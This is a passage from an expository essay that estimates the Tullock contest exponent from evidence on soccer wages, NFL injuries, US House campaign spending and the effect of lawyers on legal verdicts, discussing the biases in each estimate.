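The last two columns assume neutral ground. Each elasticity is the percentage by which a team's probability of winning rises when its players' value increases by 1% and its opponent is equally good. In each league the home and away elasticities add up to r. The paper reports away elasticities of 0.60 or more for every league, but its formula gives such values only for England, so the table uses the formula's results.

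Yildizparlak concludes from the larger away figures that talent matters more to the visitors, which is true only in relative terms. When two equal English teams meet, the home side wins 46% of the time and the away side 26%. An extra 1% of talent raises the home side's chance of winning by 0.43%, or about 0.20 of a percentage point. It raises the away side's chance by 0.63%, which is only about 0.16 of a percentage point because that chance starts lower.

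Market values avoid some of the problems with payroll. They cover only the players who start, so an injured star drops out, and a young player counts at his estimated worth rather than his wage. Leicester City signed Riyad Mahrez for £425,000 in 2014, and by August 2016 Transfermarkt valued him at £25.5 million. The drawback is that market values react to results, since players tend to look better when their team keeps winning. Yildizparlak replies that Transfermarkt normally revises its figures only two or three times a year, and points out that many Leicester players lost value in the season when the club unexpectedly won the league.

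Wage data give broadly similar results. Peeters and Szymanski (2013), in *Financial Fair Play in European football*, analyzed 23,592 matches from England, Spain, Italy and France, using each club's total wage bill for the season. They used an ordered probit, a model for ordered outcomes such as loss, draw and win. For evenly matched teams on neutral ground, multiplying the probit coefficients by a little over 2 gives an approximate r for wins against losses. The table shows the converted values for the top division in each country.

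| Country | Wages, no allowance for club efficiency | Wages, constant for each club | Wages, efficiency inferred from other data | Market values (Yildizparlak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Spain | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Italy | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| France | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The first and last columns agree well for Spain and Italy but less well for England and France. Most estimates fall between about 0.5 and 1.5, similar to those for American football and hockey and well above those for baseball.

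In soccer, the exponent r evidently depends on the league and its labor market as well as on the rules of the game. All of these leagues play by the same rules, yet the English figure is well above the Spanish one on either measure of talent. The second divisions differ even more. In England, the estimate that doesn't adjust for efficiency drops from about 1.5 in the top division to 0.5 in the one below. Yildizparlak doesn't explain the differences between countries. Money may track talent less closely in some leagues than in others. For example, a newly relegated club may still be paying first-division wages to players whose performance no longer justifies them.

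### Clubs that get more out of the same players

Good coaching, scouting and medical care allow some clubs to win more than their wages would predict. Henriques Pereira and Lang (2025), in *Transforming talent into performance*, cite several studies that found lasting differences of this kind. Their own contribution is a theoretical model that uses the Tullock formula with r equal to 1, multiplies each club's talent by a measure of its efficiency, and calculates how much talent the clubs would then buy.

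How much an efficient club spends depends on what its owners want, and this can bias estimates of r. Suppose two clubs have equally large markets but one is twice as efficient. If both maximize profit, the efficient club in the model spends about 30% less than its rival and still wins 59% of the time. A regression on pairs of clubs like these would estimate r at −1, implying that spending more makes a team lose, although the true value is 1.

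Now suppose that both clubs care only about winning and spend everything they earn. A club that is 20% more efficient than its rival earns more, spends 46% more and wins 64% of the time. The regression's estimate of r, about 1.5, then includes the effect of better coaching as well as the effect of wages.

In practice clubs also differ in market size and other respects, so these cases are extreme. They still suggest that the bias may run in opposite directions in American and European leagues. Economists generally assume that American owners want profit, while Peeters and Szymanski see good reasons to doubt that European clubs do.

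Peeters and Szymanski tried to remove this bias in two ways. First, they gave every club its own constant. Second, they inferred efficiency from the manager's tenure and the value of the club's stadium and other fixed assets, reasoning that clubs fire unsuccessful managers and that efficient clubs have more reason to build. Adding the constants reduced the estimate of r in England from about 1.5 to 0.6. English clubs with high wages also tended to have high constants (a correlation of 0.57), as the win-maximizing version of the model would predict. In France the correlation was only 0.08, and r hardly changed.

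Estimates with club constants may understate the return to wages, however, as Peeters and Szymanski acknowledge. These estimates use only year-to-year changes in a club's wages, but most of the difference between Manchester United and a small club is there every year. The constant absorbs all of that lasting difference, including any part that wages produced. The true figure for England probably lies between 0.6 and 1.5, a wide range for one of the world's most closely studied leagues.

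### Do wages buy wins, or do wins pay for wages?

Success brings in money, and clubs spend much of it on players, so wages and wins could be correlated even if wages had no effect on winning. Carmichael, McHale and Thomas (2010), in *Maintaining Market Position*, studied how success, revenue and wages were linked in the Premier League from the 1998–99 season to 2004–05. The points a club won in a season had a correlation of 0.79 with its share of the league's total wages and 0.82 with its share of revenue. They estimated separate equations for success, revenue and wages, and found that skilled play led to success, success went with higher revenue, and clubs paid more for players who performed better. They concluded that rich clubs can stay rich by buying the players who keep them winning.

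Winning may also raise payroll by bringing in revenue that clubs can spend on wages. Peeters and Szymanski estimated that an English club that wins 1% more points, relative to the rest of its league, earns about 0.26% more revenue. In Spain, Italy and France the figure is around 0.4%. In the data of Carmichael and colleagues, one standard deviation is 29% for points and 47% for wage shares. By the English estimate, a club with 29% more points than average would earn about 7% more revenue in that season, which is far too little to generate wage differences of that size. Decades of success might be enough, since a club that keeps winning gains supporters and builds a bigger stadium, and the estimate does not capture these gradual gains.

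Peeters and Szymanski also corrected for the effect of a season's results on the same season's wages. They predicted each club's wages from what it had paid the season before, which the current season's results cannot have influenced, and used that prediction to correct the estimate. All the wage figures in the table above include this correction. It deals with win bonuses and mid-season signings, but not with a club that has been well run for ten years and was therefore both rich and good in the previous season too. Henriques Pereira and Lang cite another study of timing, by Hall, Szymanski and Zimbalist (2002), as evidence that wages cause success in English soccer, but timing alone cannot settle the matter, for the same reason.

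Better evidence comes from injuries, which take talent off the field without warning. The NFL sets a hard cap on each team's payroll, and an injured player's salary still counts towards it, so the team cannot simply hire an equally good replacement. Gregory-Smith used this to measure the effect of losing players a team has already paid for.

The cleanest test used mid-game injuries to quarterbacks. Gregory-Smith identified games in which the backup took over and the starter then appeared on the official injury list, which excludes most cases where a coach benched a healthy quarterback for playing badly. Losing the starter lowered the team's chance of winning by 28 percentage points, and an injury to the opposing quarterback raised it by the same amount. Bettors had not foreseen these injuries, since the betting market's pre-game forecasts were the same on average for teams that would lose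 their quarterback as for those that would not.

For every $10 million by which the injured starter's salary exceeded the backup's, the team's chance of winning fell by about 6.6 percentage points. This result is unlikely to be due to winning teams having more money for wages, since the salaries were fixed long before the game and the injury was an accident.

A broader test covered players at every position who were already unable to play. When a team had $15.25 million more in injured players than its opponent, its chance of winning fell by 9 percentage points. That sum was about 12% of the average salary cap in those years. If losing 12% of a payroll turns an even game into a 41% chance, r is roughly 3. After Gregory-Smith controlled for the teams' wage bills, form and other characteristics, the effect was about 40% smaller, which would put r a little below 2.

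Both conversions are rough, but they are higher than the estimates of 0.98 and 1.27 from season payrolls. The payroll estimates may be too low because payroll is a poor proxy. A sudden absence may also do more damage than a permanently smaller budget, because the team has built its tactics around the missing player. Some reverse causation may remain in the broader test, since a team with nothing left to play for has less reason to hurry an injured player back. The injuries are therefore much better as evidence that talent causes wins than as a measurement of r. They do make it unlikely that the payroll estimates for football mostly reflect successful teams paying more.

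### From a game to a season

All of the exponents so far are for single games, but the playoffs in baseball, hockey and basketball consist mainly of series of up to seven games. Near even odds, the best-of-seven formula multiplies r by 2.19, raising it from 0.16 to about 0.35 in baseball, from 0.74 to 1.6 in hockey and from 1.54 to 3.4 in basketball. A team with twice its opponent's payroll would win the series 56% of the time in baseball, 76% in hockey and 92% in basketball.

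A baseball team with twice the payroll of every opponent would have only a 53% chance of winning each game, an advantage that would be hard to notice in a week of games. Over a full 162-game season, though, it would have about a 74% chance of winning more than half its games.

League tables follow payroll much more closely than individual results do, because a modest advantage in each match adds up over a season. In Carmichael and colleagues' data, wage shares account for about 62% of the variation in points after a 38-match season. When Peeters and Szymanski used wages to explain single matches in England, the fit was only 0.05 on a standard measure that runs from 0 to 1. The two measures are not strictly comparable and the samples differ, but the contrast is about what one would expect.

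The same accumulation can make the effect of a change in spending look large by the end of a season. Peeters and Szymanski simulated what would have happened in 2009–10 if European soccer's new break-even rules had stopped owners from covering large losses. Their model gave Manchester City, whose owner was spending heavily, 76 points without the rules, enough to challenge for the top places, and 57 under the strictest version, enough for the middle of the table.

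Gonzalez-Eiras and colleagues note that baseball, where r is lowest, also has the longest season, and an earlier version of their model predicts that leagues would choose longer seasons where r is lower. The extra games do not fully make up for baseball's low r. If two teams played each other for an entire season, 162 games would multiply baseball's r by about 10, to around 1.6, while the NFL's 16 games would raise football's to about 3.

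These season-long figures are probably too high, because one piece of bad luck can last all season. The Indianapolis Colts lost 14 of their 16 games in 2011 after a neck injury kept their quarterback, Peyton Manning, out all year.

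## Elections: campaign spending and votes

Campaigns raise much of their money during the contest, from donors who have a fair idea of who is winning. This makes r harder to estimate for elections than for sports, where teams settle most of their payroll before the season starts. The vote count helps, because it shows how close the loser came as well as who won. Most of the research concerns the US House of Representatives, where all 435 seats come up for election every two years and usable spending records begin in 1972.

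### A puzzle about incumbents

Gary Jacobson's *The Effects of Campaign Spending in Congressional Elections* (1978) found that challengers' spending affected the results of the 1972 and 1974 elections much more than incumbents' spending did. His *The Effects of Campaign Spending in House Elections* (1990) reports the same pattern six elections later, with challengers who spent more winning more votes and incumbents who spent more winning fewer.

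Incumbents who spend more tend to get fewer votes, because they spend most when they face strong challengers, who take votes from them. In a regression that controls for the challenger's spending, the incumbent's spending has a positive effect, but it is so small that Jacobson needed several years of data to distinguish it from zero.

*The Spending Game* (Erikson and Palfrey, 1993) covers 1,317 northern House races from 1974 to 1988 with incumbents past their first term. Its simplest regression controls for the district's partisanship, the incumbent's previous result and whether the challenger had held office before. In it, doubling the challenger's spending lowered the incumbent's vote by about 2.5 percentage points, while doubling the incumbent's spending had no measurable effect.

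Jacobson argues that spending helps incumbents less than challengers because voters have already heard plenty about their representative before the campaign begins, whereas most challengers start out unknown and need money to introduce themselves. Erikson and Palfrey doubt this. Surveys show that most voters know little about their representative either, and incumbents have at least proved that they can win an election. If incumbents' money were useless, it would be hard to explain why they collect so much of it and why challengers don't simply outspend and defeat them.

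The puzzle may instead come from candidate strengths that researchers cannot measure. If a challenger is unusually charming, donors give more and the incumbent spends more in defense. Votes won by charm then appear in the regression as votes won by the challenger's spending and lost by the incumbent's. Donors do seem to respond to close races. *Betting on the right horse*, which uses House elections from 1974 to 2024, finds that corporate contributions rise in a district after its incumbent dies. The death changes how competitive the seat is for reasons unrelated to fundraising.

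### From votes to victories

These are effects on votes, but r measures the effect on the chance of winning. The two are easy to confuse because a vote share can have a Tullock exponent of its own. Let V be the first candidate's share of the two-party vote, and suppose that

ln(V / (1 − V)) = c + m · ln(x / y) + e

Here c covers known advantages such as the district's partisanship, and e is everything that nobody could predict. The exponent for vote share is m. The first candidate wins if V is above one half, which makes the left side positive, so the candidate wins whenever e is greater than −c − m · ln(x / y). If e follows a logistic distribution, a bell curve with slightly fatter tails than the normal, and its scale is s, then

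ln(odds of winning) = c / s + (m / s) · ln(x / y)

This is the odds form of the Tullock formula, with r equal to m / s.

Suppose m is 0.05 and e has a standard deviation of 0.2, or about 5 percentage points of the vote in a close race. A logistic distribution's scale is its standard deviation times √3 / π, so s is 0.11 and r is about 0.45. A candidate who outspends an equal opponent two to one can then expect only 50.9% of the vote, but wins 58% of the time. If voters were more predictable, so that the standard deviation were half as large, r would be 0.9, even though money would persuade no more people.

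For a close race, the same conversion in percentage points is

r ≈ 2.6 · d / σ

where d is the number of points a candidate gains by doubling spending relative to the opponent, and σ is the standard deviation of the unpredictable part of the vote. (With normally distributed noise, 2.6 becomes about 2.3.) Except where noted, the values of r in the rest of this section come from applying this formula to published results. The researchers themselves did not report them.

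How unpredictable an election is depends on who is predicting it. Erikson and Palfrey's regressions typically miss an incumbent's vote by about 5 points. But when they used a similar conversion to model how much candidates would choose to spend, the model fitted best if candidates expected their predictions to be off by 13 points. With that much uncertainty, r would be less than half as large.

A model can also fix r by assumption instead of estimating it. *Competition and Free-Riding in Electoral Campaigns with Outside Spending* (Kenkel and Meisels, 2023) models House elections from 2004 to 2020. It assumes that a candidate's appeal rises with the log of spending and that random shocks to the district have a standard bell-like shape. These assumptions set both m and s to 1, so r is also 1, apart from a small adjustment that lets a candidate with no money win. The paper uses the data to estimate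 how effective each group's dollars are, not to estimate r.

### Seats without an incumbent

The simplest way around the incumbent puzzle is to study races without an incumbent. Erikson and Palfrey studied 168 such northern races between 1972 and 1980 and another 102 between 1982 and 1990. They predicted each result from the district's presidential vote, the election year and the difference in log spending. Doubling spending relative to the opponent added 2.8 points in the 1970s and 3.1 in the 1980s, and the predictions typically missed by 6 points. These figures imply an r of about 1.2 in the 1970s and 1.4 in the 1980s, so a candidate who spent twice as much as the opponent would win an otherwise even race about 70% of the time.

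Erikson and Palfrey treat these estimates as unbiased because neither candidate has the advantages of incumbency. They also measured district partisanship well, since adding the district's previous House result to a regression that included the presidential vote did not improve the prediction. But donors also judge the candidates, and district partisanship does not capture differences in the candidates' appeal. If the more appealing candidate attracts more money, an estimated r of 1.2 or 1.4 is too high.

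Brown (2009), in *Campaign spending and spurious correlations*, thinks that spending appears to win votes mostly because candidates who are likely to win can raise more money. Self-financed campaigns can separate the effect of spending from that of fundraising ability, because their budgets do not depend on donors' confidence. Jon Corzine spent $62 million of his own money to win a New Jersey Senate seat in 2000, more than double the previous record for self-financing. One win is little evidence that spending works, and rich people who run for office are unusual in other ways.

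### Looking for an instrument

In races with an incumbent, researchers have looked for an instrumental variable to separate cause from effect. The political scientists Donald Green and Jonathan Krasno proposed the incumbent's spending in the previous election, reasoning that some politicians like raising money more than others do. For the 1978 elections, they estimated that an extra $100,000 added 4.9 points to a challenger's vote share and 4.5 to an incumbent's. Without the instrument, the estimates were 3.3 and 0.2.

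Jacobson objected that returns to spending diminish. When he used logs of both candidates' spending, challengers' spending had about twice the effect of incumbents', even with the instrument. Across five elections between 1976 and 1986, the challenger's coefficient was always 1.9 to 2.9 times as large as the incumbent's. By Green and Krasno's estimate, an incumbent within three points of defeat could reach a comfortable 60% of the vote by spending about $180,000. Jacobson pointed out that incumbents who lost between 1978 and 1986 fell short by less than three points on average, yet two-thirds of them had spent more than $180,000. This is hard to square with a model in which every dollar has the same effect, but it doesn't show that their spending achieved nothing, since they might otherwise have lost by more.

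The political scientist Alan Abramowitz found a subtler problem with the instrument. An incumbent who faced a strong challenger two years earlier probably spent a lot and won fewer votes than usual. If the current challenger is ordinary, the incumbent's vote recovers, and the regression attributes the recovery to a taste for fundraising. Erikson and Palfrey tested this by adding the previous challenger's spending and experience to their version of the regression. The estimated gain to an incumbent from doubling spending fell from 1.7 points to 0.6.

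Jacobson also used an ABC News and *Washington Post* poll that interviewed the same voters twice in 1986. Comparing each voter's two interviews controls for any liking for a candidate that the voter already had at the first. Over the last six weeks of the campaign, challengers' spending explained changes in voting intentions far better than incumbents' spending did. Candidates who are gaining ground can still attract more money, so the poll reduces the problem without eliminating it.

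One possible instrument for spending in Senate races is a candidate's personal wealth, which makes it easier to pay for a campaign. With wealth and similar variables as instruments, the estimated marginal effects of incumbents' and challengers' spending are roughly equal, and the incumbent's spending advantage in an average race raises the incumbent's vote share by an estimated 6%. A weakness of this method is that wealth may also win votes in other ways, for instance if voters admire successful business people.

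Erikson and Palfrey suspected that a good instrument might not exist, since almost anything that affects donations also affects votes. They instead estimated how strongly spending responds to the expected vote, and attributed the rest of the correlation between money and votes to the effect of spending. By their estimates, doubling an incumbent's spending gained 2.1 points, while doubling a challenger's had almost no effect, which reversed the puzzling earlier finding that challengers' spending mattered more.

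That result assumes that candidates can foresee everything that will affect the vote, including what the researcher cannot measure. The simple regression is correct if candidates know nothing the researcher doesn't. The truth is presumably somewhere in between. If candidates foresee 64% of what the researcher misses, spending is equally effective for both sides, and doubling it adds 1.1 points, which would make r about 0.5 or 0.6. But nobody has measured how much candidates foresee, and the 64% is simply the value that makes the two effects equal. The same records can therefore support either side of the dispute, depending on how well candidates are assumed to know their own chances.

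### Races that everyone expects to be close

Erikson and Palfrey also found a group of races in which that assumption should matter less. A campaign gains most from an extra vote when the result is likely to be nearly tied, so the value of spending peaks when the candidates expect to split the vote equally and falls as either becomes the favorite. Near that peak, the value of spending changes little with a candidate's prospects, so a candidate who is a point stronger or weaker than the researcher thinks will spend about the same amount. Hidden strengths then have little influence on spending, and a simple regression should be roughly right. Farther from the peak, the value changes faster, so hidden strengths affect spending more and the regression should go wrong.

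Erikson and Palfrey sorted races by the vote the incumbent could expect before accounting for money. In the 32 races where that was below 52%, doubling spending gained the incumbent 3.3 points and the challenger 2.8. The incumbent's gain was only 1.6 points in the 120 races between 52% and 57%, and 0.7 between 62% and 67%. In theory, the challenger's gain should have grown as the incumbent's shrank, but this pattern was less clear. The challenger's gain rose to 3.5 points between 57% and 62%, then fell. The published version, *Equilibrium in Campaign Spending Games* (Erikson and Palfrey, 2000), likewise reports that the comparison of close and safe races confirms the theory.

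If we take the average of the two gains in the closest races and assume unpredictable variation of about 5 points, r is about 1.6. With only 32 races, the margin of error is at least 0.7 either way. The argument also applies only to money that responds to how close a race is. Some donors give to the likely winner because they want a friend in office, and their money could still make the estimate of r too high.

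### The same two candidates, twice

Some challengers lose and run again against the same incumbent. Levitt (1994), in *Using Repeat Challengers to Estimate the Effect of Campaign Spending on Election Outcomes*, compared these rematches with the original races. Differences between the candidates, such as in charm, presumably stay the same, so a change in the vote must come from changes in spending or other circumstances. Levitt found that challengers' spending had about a tenth of the effect that earlier studies had reported, and that spending by either candidate had an extremely small effect.

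In Erikson and Palfrey's simple regression, doubling a challenger's budget is associated with a gain of 2.5 points. If the effect were a tenth of that, or 0.25 points, r would be only about 0.1. A candidate with ten times the opponent's money would then win an otherwise even race 56% of the time.

Comparing rematches removes lasting differences between candidates more convincingly than any of the other methods, but it may also remove part of the effect of money. If a challenger's main problem is obscurity, spending in the first campaign may have solved much of it, which makes the second result depend less on the second budget. Errors in the spending records also matter more when the comparison uses changes between the two races, and this pulls the estimate towards zero. Challengers who get a rematch have usually done respectably the first time, so the results may not apply to complete unknowns.

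### How large r might be

Shakhgildyan's curve for House races needs no conversion because it gives the chance of winning directly. It implies an r of about 0.7 between equal spending and a four-to-one advantage for the incumbent. Most of the curve describes favorites winning, and its upper end depends on very few upsets. Shakhgildyan dropped one race as an outlier because the challenger won with a spending ratio above 20. The estimated curve reaches 100% when the incumbent spends seven times as much, whereas the Tullock formula stays below 100% at any finite ratio.

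| Evidence | Points gained by doubling spending | Unpredictable variation, in points | r for winning a seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open seats, 1970s (Erikson and Palfrey) | 2.8 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Open seats, 1980s (Erikson and Palfrey) | 3.1 | 6 | 1.4 |
| Closest races with an incumbent (Erikson and Palfrey) | 3.1 | about 5 | 1.6 |
| Equal effects for both sides (Erikson and Palfrey) | 1.1 | 5 to 6.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
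| Rematches (Levitt) | about 0.25 | about 5 | 0.1 |
| Curve of winning rates (Shakhgildyan) | not needed | not needed | 0.7 |

The top three figures are probably too high, since donors can recognize good candidates and may give them more money. If candidate quality accounted for a third of the apparent gain from spending in open seats, r would be a little under 0.9. The figure for rematches is probably too low for a typical race, for the reasons above. A value of r between about 0.3 and 1 seems more believable than either extreme, but this is a judgment, since the sizes of these biases are unknown.

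These figures all assume that the candidates are otherwise evenly matched, which they rarely are. Kawai and Sunada estimate in *Estimating Candidate Valence* that incumbents' personal appeal is worth about 9.2 percentage points more than their challengers'. To offset that in an evenly divided district, a challenger would have to spend more than 8 times as much as the incumbent if doubling spending is worth 3 points, and more than 300 times as much if it is worth 1.1 points.

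### Small budgets and large ones

Going from $1 to $2 wins nobody any votes, but a constant r implies that every doubling of the budget has the same effect. Erikson and Palfrey therefore add $5,000 to every candidate's spending before taking logs. When they add $1 instead, the estimated effect of doubling a challenger's budget falls from 2.5 points to 0.7, because going from nothing to a few thousand dollars now counts as many doublings. The way a study handles candidates who have no chance of winning can thus change its estimate more than threefold.

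It is less clear how quickly returns diminish among larger budgets. Jacobson fitted a curve that could range from a straight line (coded as 1) to a logarithm (coded as 0). For challengers in 1978 the best-fitting value was 0.28, so returns diminished, but somewhat less sharply than with a logarithm. *How Money Drives US Congressional Elections* (Ferguson, Jorgensen and Chen, 2016) reports that straight lines describe the relation between money and major-party votes well in all House and Senate elections from 1980 to 2014. A good fit can't show whether money wins votes or popularity attracts money, so the paper uses a more elaborate statistical model to deal with the second possibility.

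Campaign spending may also affect later elections. In *Campaign Spending and Incumbency* (1998), Erikson and Palfrey find evidence that new spending becomes less effective as incumbents gain seniority, but that its effects accumulate to their long-term advantage. If so, an incumbent's edge over a challenger who spends the same amount would partly reflect spending in earlier campaigns, which a regression on one year's budgets would miss.

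### When both sides spend more

Doubling both budgets does not affect either side's chance of winning if the two sides have the same exponent, but it helps challengers if theirs is higher. Erikson and Palfrey's version of the Green and Krasno analysis gives exponents of about 0.9 for incumbents and 1.5 for challengers. With these exponents, doubling both budgets in an even race would lower the incumbent's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. This is why Jacobson warned that limits on campaign spending would protect incumbents. If the exponents are equal, however, a limit that forces both candidates to spend the same amount hurts whoever would have spent more, usually the incumbent.

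Shakhgildyan also simulated a subsidy that made fundraising as cheap for challengers as for incumbents, and let the candidates respond to each other. The subsidy cut the incumbents' winning rate only to 90%, compared with 85% under equal spending, partly because incumbents raised their own average spending from $1.06 million to $1.85 million. Challengers' average spending rose from $0.40 million to $1.05 million. The exact figures again depend on the assumption that luck is unrelated to spending, but it is plausible that incumbents would offset part of the subsidy. A subsidy can therefore have a much smaller effect than one would predict from r by assuming that the opponent does not react.

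Candidates in actual campaigns also tend to match each other's spending. In Erikson and Palfrey's data, incumbents spent on average about 2.7 times as much as their challengers, but most of that lead was in safe seats, where it did not change who won. In competitive races the two sides spent similar amounts. Both sides can therefore spend very large sums on a close election without either gaining much of an advantage.

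Spending by outside groups also makes it harder to measure how much each side spent. Kenkel and Meisels note that about 45% of House candidates in contested elections since 2004 had at least two outside groups spending on their behalf. If those groups spend more where their candidate has less money, the candidate's budget is a poor measure of the side's total spending. Most studies have found that outside spending has limited effects on congressional races, while evidence from state elections is mixed but generally points to stronger effects.

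### From one seat to a majority

An exponent r for a single seat is hard to apply to control of the House, because national opinion moves many seats at once. In Erikson and Palfrey's open seats, after allowing for money and the district's partisanship, Democrats did 8.3 points better in 1974 than in 1972, but only 2.4 points better in 1978 than in 1972. If luck were instead independent in each of the 435 seats, the best-of-n formula would multiply r by nearly 17, raising an r of 1.2 to 20.

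These national swings had a standard deviation of about 3.6 points over the five elections from 1972 to 1980, and they do not average out across seats. Even if all local luck canceled out, a party that doubled its relative spending everywhere would gain 2.8 points against a national swing of that size, which gives an r of about 2 for winning a majority. This is higher than the r for one seat, but a tenth of what the formula for independent contests would give.

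### Lobbying

Economists also model lobbying as a contest, usually with an assumed r. *Inside the West Wing* (Langtry 2024) sets r to 1 in a model where a government spends political capital against interest groups that want favorable laws. Inferring r from the amounts spent is difficult because it requires valuing the prize. Candidates, parties and organizations raised and spent $3 billion in the US elections of 2000, when the federal budget was $2 trillion. If two equal sides had been competing for the whole budget, the equilibrium formula would put r at 0.003, but no donor could hope to win nearly that much. Records of wins and losses may not help either, because governments can avoid fights. Before passing its health care law, the Obama administration dropped a plan to allow imports of cheaper medicines, and the pharmaceutical industry agreed to contribute $80 billion towards wider insurance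 coverage and paid for advertisements supporting the law. In Langtry's model, a government facing sufficiently harmful demands makes such deals until it is certain to win every remaining fight. A regression on the contested votes could not then estimate r, because the government would never lose one.

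## Litigation: legal spending and verdicts

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of r from court records for patent suits, commercial disputes or ordinary claims. Economists have modeled lawsuits as contests for decades, but the estimates that Jia and colleagues review come mainly from sports, war and lab experiments. The main obstacle is that courts record who won but rarely what each side paid its lawyers. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the outcomes of 102,721 American civil cases from 835,190 filings and court orders. Its data cover the parties, the legal arguments, similar past cases and the law firms' records, but not legal spending.

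The nearest substitute is evidence on what happens when only one side has a lawyer, or when one side has the better lawyer. Estimating r from this evidence requires a model of how spending affects verdicts and a guess about how much was spent.

### How money and truth reach a verdict

In a lawsuit, unlike a ball game, one side is supposed to win. *Truth, Effort, and the Legal Battle* (Hirshleifer and Osborne, 2001) models success as depending on the defendant's true degree of fault and each side's effort. It evaluates the outcome by justice, meaning whether the plaintiff's success matches the defendant's fault, and by the two sides' total spending. Both depend on how decisive effort is relative to fault.

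A simple version of such a model uses the Tullock formula with a built-in advantage for the side with the better case. Let Y be the plaintiff's chance of winning when both sides spend the same. If both sides have the same amount at stake and r is no more than 1, they spend equally in equilibrium, so the plaintiff wins with probability Y. A higher r doesn't change that probability, but it raises total spending, which is 2r · Y · (1 − Y) times the stake. If r is 1, the two sides together spend 50% of the stake on an even case and 18% on one that the plaintiff would win nine times out of ten.

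Unequal stakes change the result. A manufacturer facing one injury claim may fear a thousand more like it, and so have four times as much to lose as the plaintiff has to gain. In equilibrium, it then spends four times as much as the plaintiff. A plaintiff who would win 80% of the time at equal spending would then win only 50% of the time if r is 1, and 67% if r is 0.5.

This model takes the ratio form for granted. Stergios Skaperdas and Samarth Vaidya derived it from the way a judge might reason, in a 2009 model that Jia and colleagues describe. Each side pays for evidence, and the side that is telling the truth gets stronger evidence for the same money. The judge sees the evidence but not the budgets, and starts with some prior belief about the defendant's guilt. By Bayes' rule, the judge multiplies the prior odds of guilt by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence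 would be if the defendant were guilty. The crucial assumption is that this ratio follows a power law:

odds of guilt = prior odds · λ · (E_P / E_D)^μ

Here E_P and E_D are the strengths of the plaintiff's and the defendant's evidence, λ is a constant, and μ measures how strongly the judge responds to a difference between the two strengths. If the strength of the evidence grows as spending raised to the power s, the odds follow the Tullock formula with r = μs. The truth and the prior belief affect only the built-in advantage. Psychologists have found that people perceive brightness and loudness according to power laws, which gives the assumption some support.

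The judge still has to turn a belief into a verdict. Skaperdas and Vaidya get the ratio form if the judge convicts with a probability equal to the believed probability of guilt. They also get it if the judge convicts whenever that belief passes a threshold, provided that the parties consider every value of the judge's prior belief equally likely. If the parties know both the prior belief and the threshold, the verdict involves no luck and the case becomes an all-pay auction with a handicap. The model gives a difference form instead if money buys a chance of finding a particular piece of evidence, such as a witness, rather than making the evidence steadily stronger. Real lawsuits probably involve both kinds of spending.

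### Disputes with one lawyer, two or none

Ashenfelter, Bloom and Dahl's *Lawyers as Agents of the Devil in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* covers 814 wage disputes between New Jersey towns and their police and fire unions from 1978 to 1995. Each side proposed a pay increase, and an arbitrator had to choose one of the two proposals. The article also includes figures from earlier research on three other kinds of dispute. In the table, the first side is the union, the mother or the plaintiff.

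| Outcome | Neither has a lawyer | First side only | Second side only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union wins wage dispute, New Jersey | 59% | 81% | 29% | 55% |
| Union wins dispute over a dismissal | 57% | 75% | 46% | 65% |
| Mother wins custody, California | 75% | 86% | 49% | 65% |
| Share of claim awarded to plaintiff, Pittsburgh | 60% | 82% | 24% | 65% |

Ashenfelter and colleagues note that if each lawyer simply added or subtracted a fixed number of percentage points, New Jersey unions would have won 51% of the cases in which both sides had one. The actual figure was 55%. Odds fit better. A lawyer multiplied the union's odds of winning by about 3.0 and the employer's by about 3.5, and these factors were almost the same whether or not the other side had a lawyer too. The disputes over dismissals and custody show nearly the same regularity, though with different factors. This is what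 the Tullock formula predicts, since each side's effort multiplies the odds by a factor that doesn't depend on the other side's effort. The difference form has the same property, however, so the pattern can't show which of the two is right. (The Pittsburgh figures fit poorly, but they are shares of a claim and not chances of winning.)

Parties with lawyers may also have had better cases, or made more modest proposals. When Ashenfelter and colleagues controlled for the two proposals in the 620 cases where they knew them, a lawyer still raised either side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points. They could not control for everything, and lawyers might refuse weak cases. This seems less of a problem in wage disputes, where a lawyer can always strengthen the case by persuading the client to ask for less. It is a serious problem in custody disputes, because a father who hires a lawyer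 probably wants custody, while many fathers without one may not have asked for it.

Changes over time also suggest that lawyers mattered in New Jersey. Employers were slower than unions to hire them, and in years when employers narrowed the gap in lawyer use by 10 percentage points, they won about 4.7 points more of their cases. By the end of the period, each side had a lawyer roughly 90% of the time. The results were then much the same as if neither side had hired one, but both had to pay legal fees.

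### Lawyers assigned at random

Since 1993, Philadelphia's court has assigned every fifth murder defendant who cannot afford a lawyer to the public defenders' office, while judges appoint private lawyers for the other four, so chance determines which kind of lawyer a defendant gets. Anderson and Heaton (2012), in *How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?*, used this rule to compare the outcomes of 3,157 defendants charged between 1994 and 2005.

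Many defendants changed lawyers soon after the assignment. At their formal arraignment, 59% of those assigned to the public defenders had one, compared with 15.5% of the others. The murder conviction rate was 54.3% in the first group and 56.5% in the second, a difference of 2.2 percentage points. Since assignment changed representation by only 44 points, having a public defender reduced the conviction rate by 2.2 / 0.44, or about 5 points. Anderson and Heaton prefer an estimate of 11 points, which also accounts for the charges and the defendant's criminal record. Its standard error is 5.6 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 22 points.

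The effect on life sentences was clearer. Public defenders reduced the chance of one by 16 percentage points, from 26% among defendants assigned private lawyers. But they had no significant effect on whether a defendant was found guilty of any charge, as about 80% were. Their clients were more likely to plead guilty, and Anderson and Heaton think many avoided a murder conviction by pleading to lesser charges. Whether the better lawyers won more often therefore depends on whether a win means avoiding any conviction or avoiding a life sentence.

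Anderson and Heaton also ran an ordinary regression, which compares defendants by the lawyer they ended up with, and found no reduction in murder convictions. Most studies of lawyers have had to rely on such comparisons, and the Philadelphia result suggests that they can miss a substantial effect.

Ashenfelter and colleagues mention three trials in which other researchers randomly offered lawyers to people who might otherwise have had none. Stapleton and Teitelbaum found in 1972 that the offer significantly helped juveniles accused of delinquency, and Seron and colleagues found in 2001 that it significantly reduced bad outcomes for tenants. In 2012 Greiner and Pattanayak found only a modest improvement for people appealing to state administrative judges. Trials like these tend to understate the effect of having a lawyer, because some people decline the offer and some who don't get an offer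 find a lawyer anyway.

### From a lawyer to an exponent

To convert any of these results into r, one needs to know how much more the side with the lawyer spent while its opponent's spending stayed the same. Then

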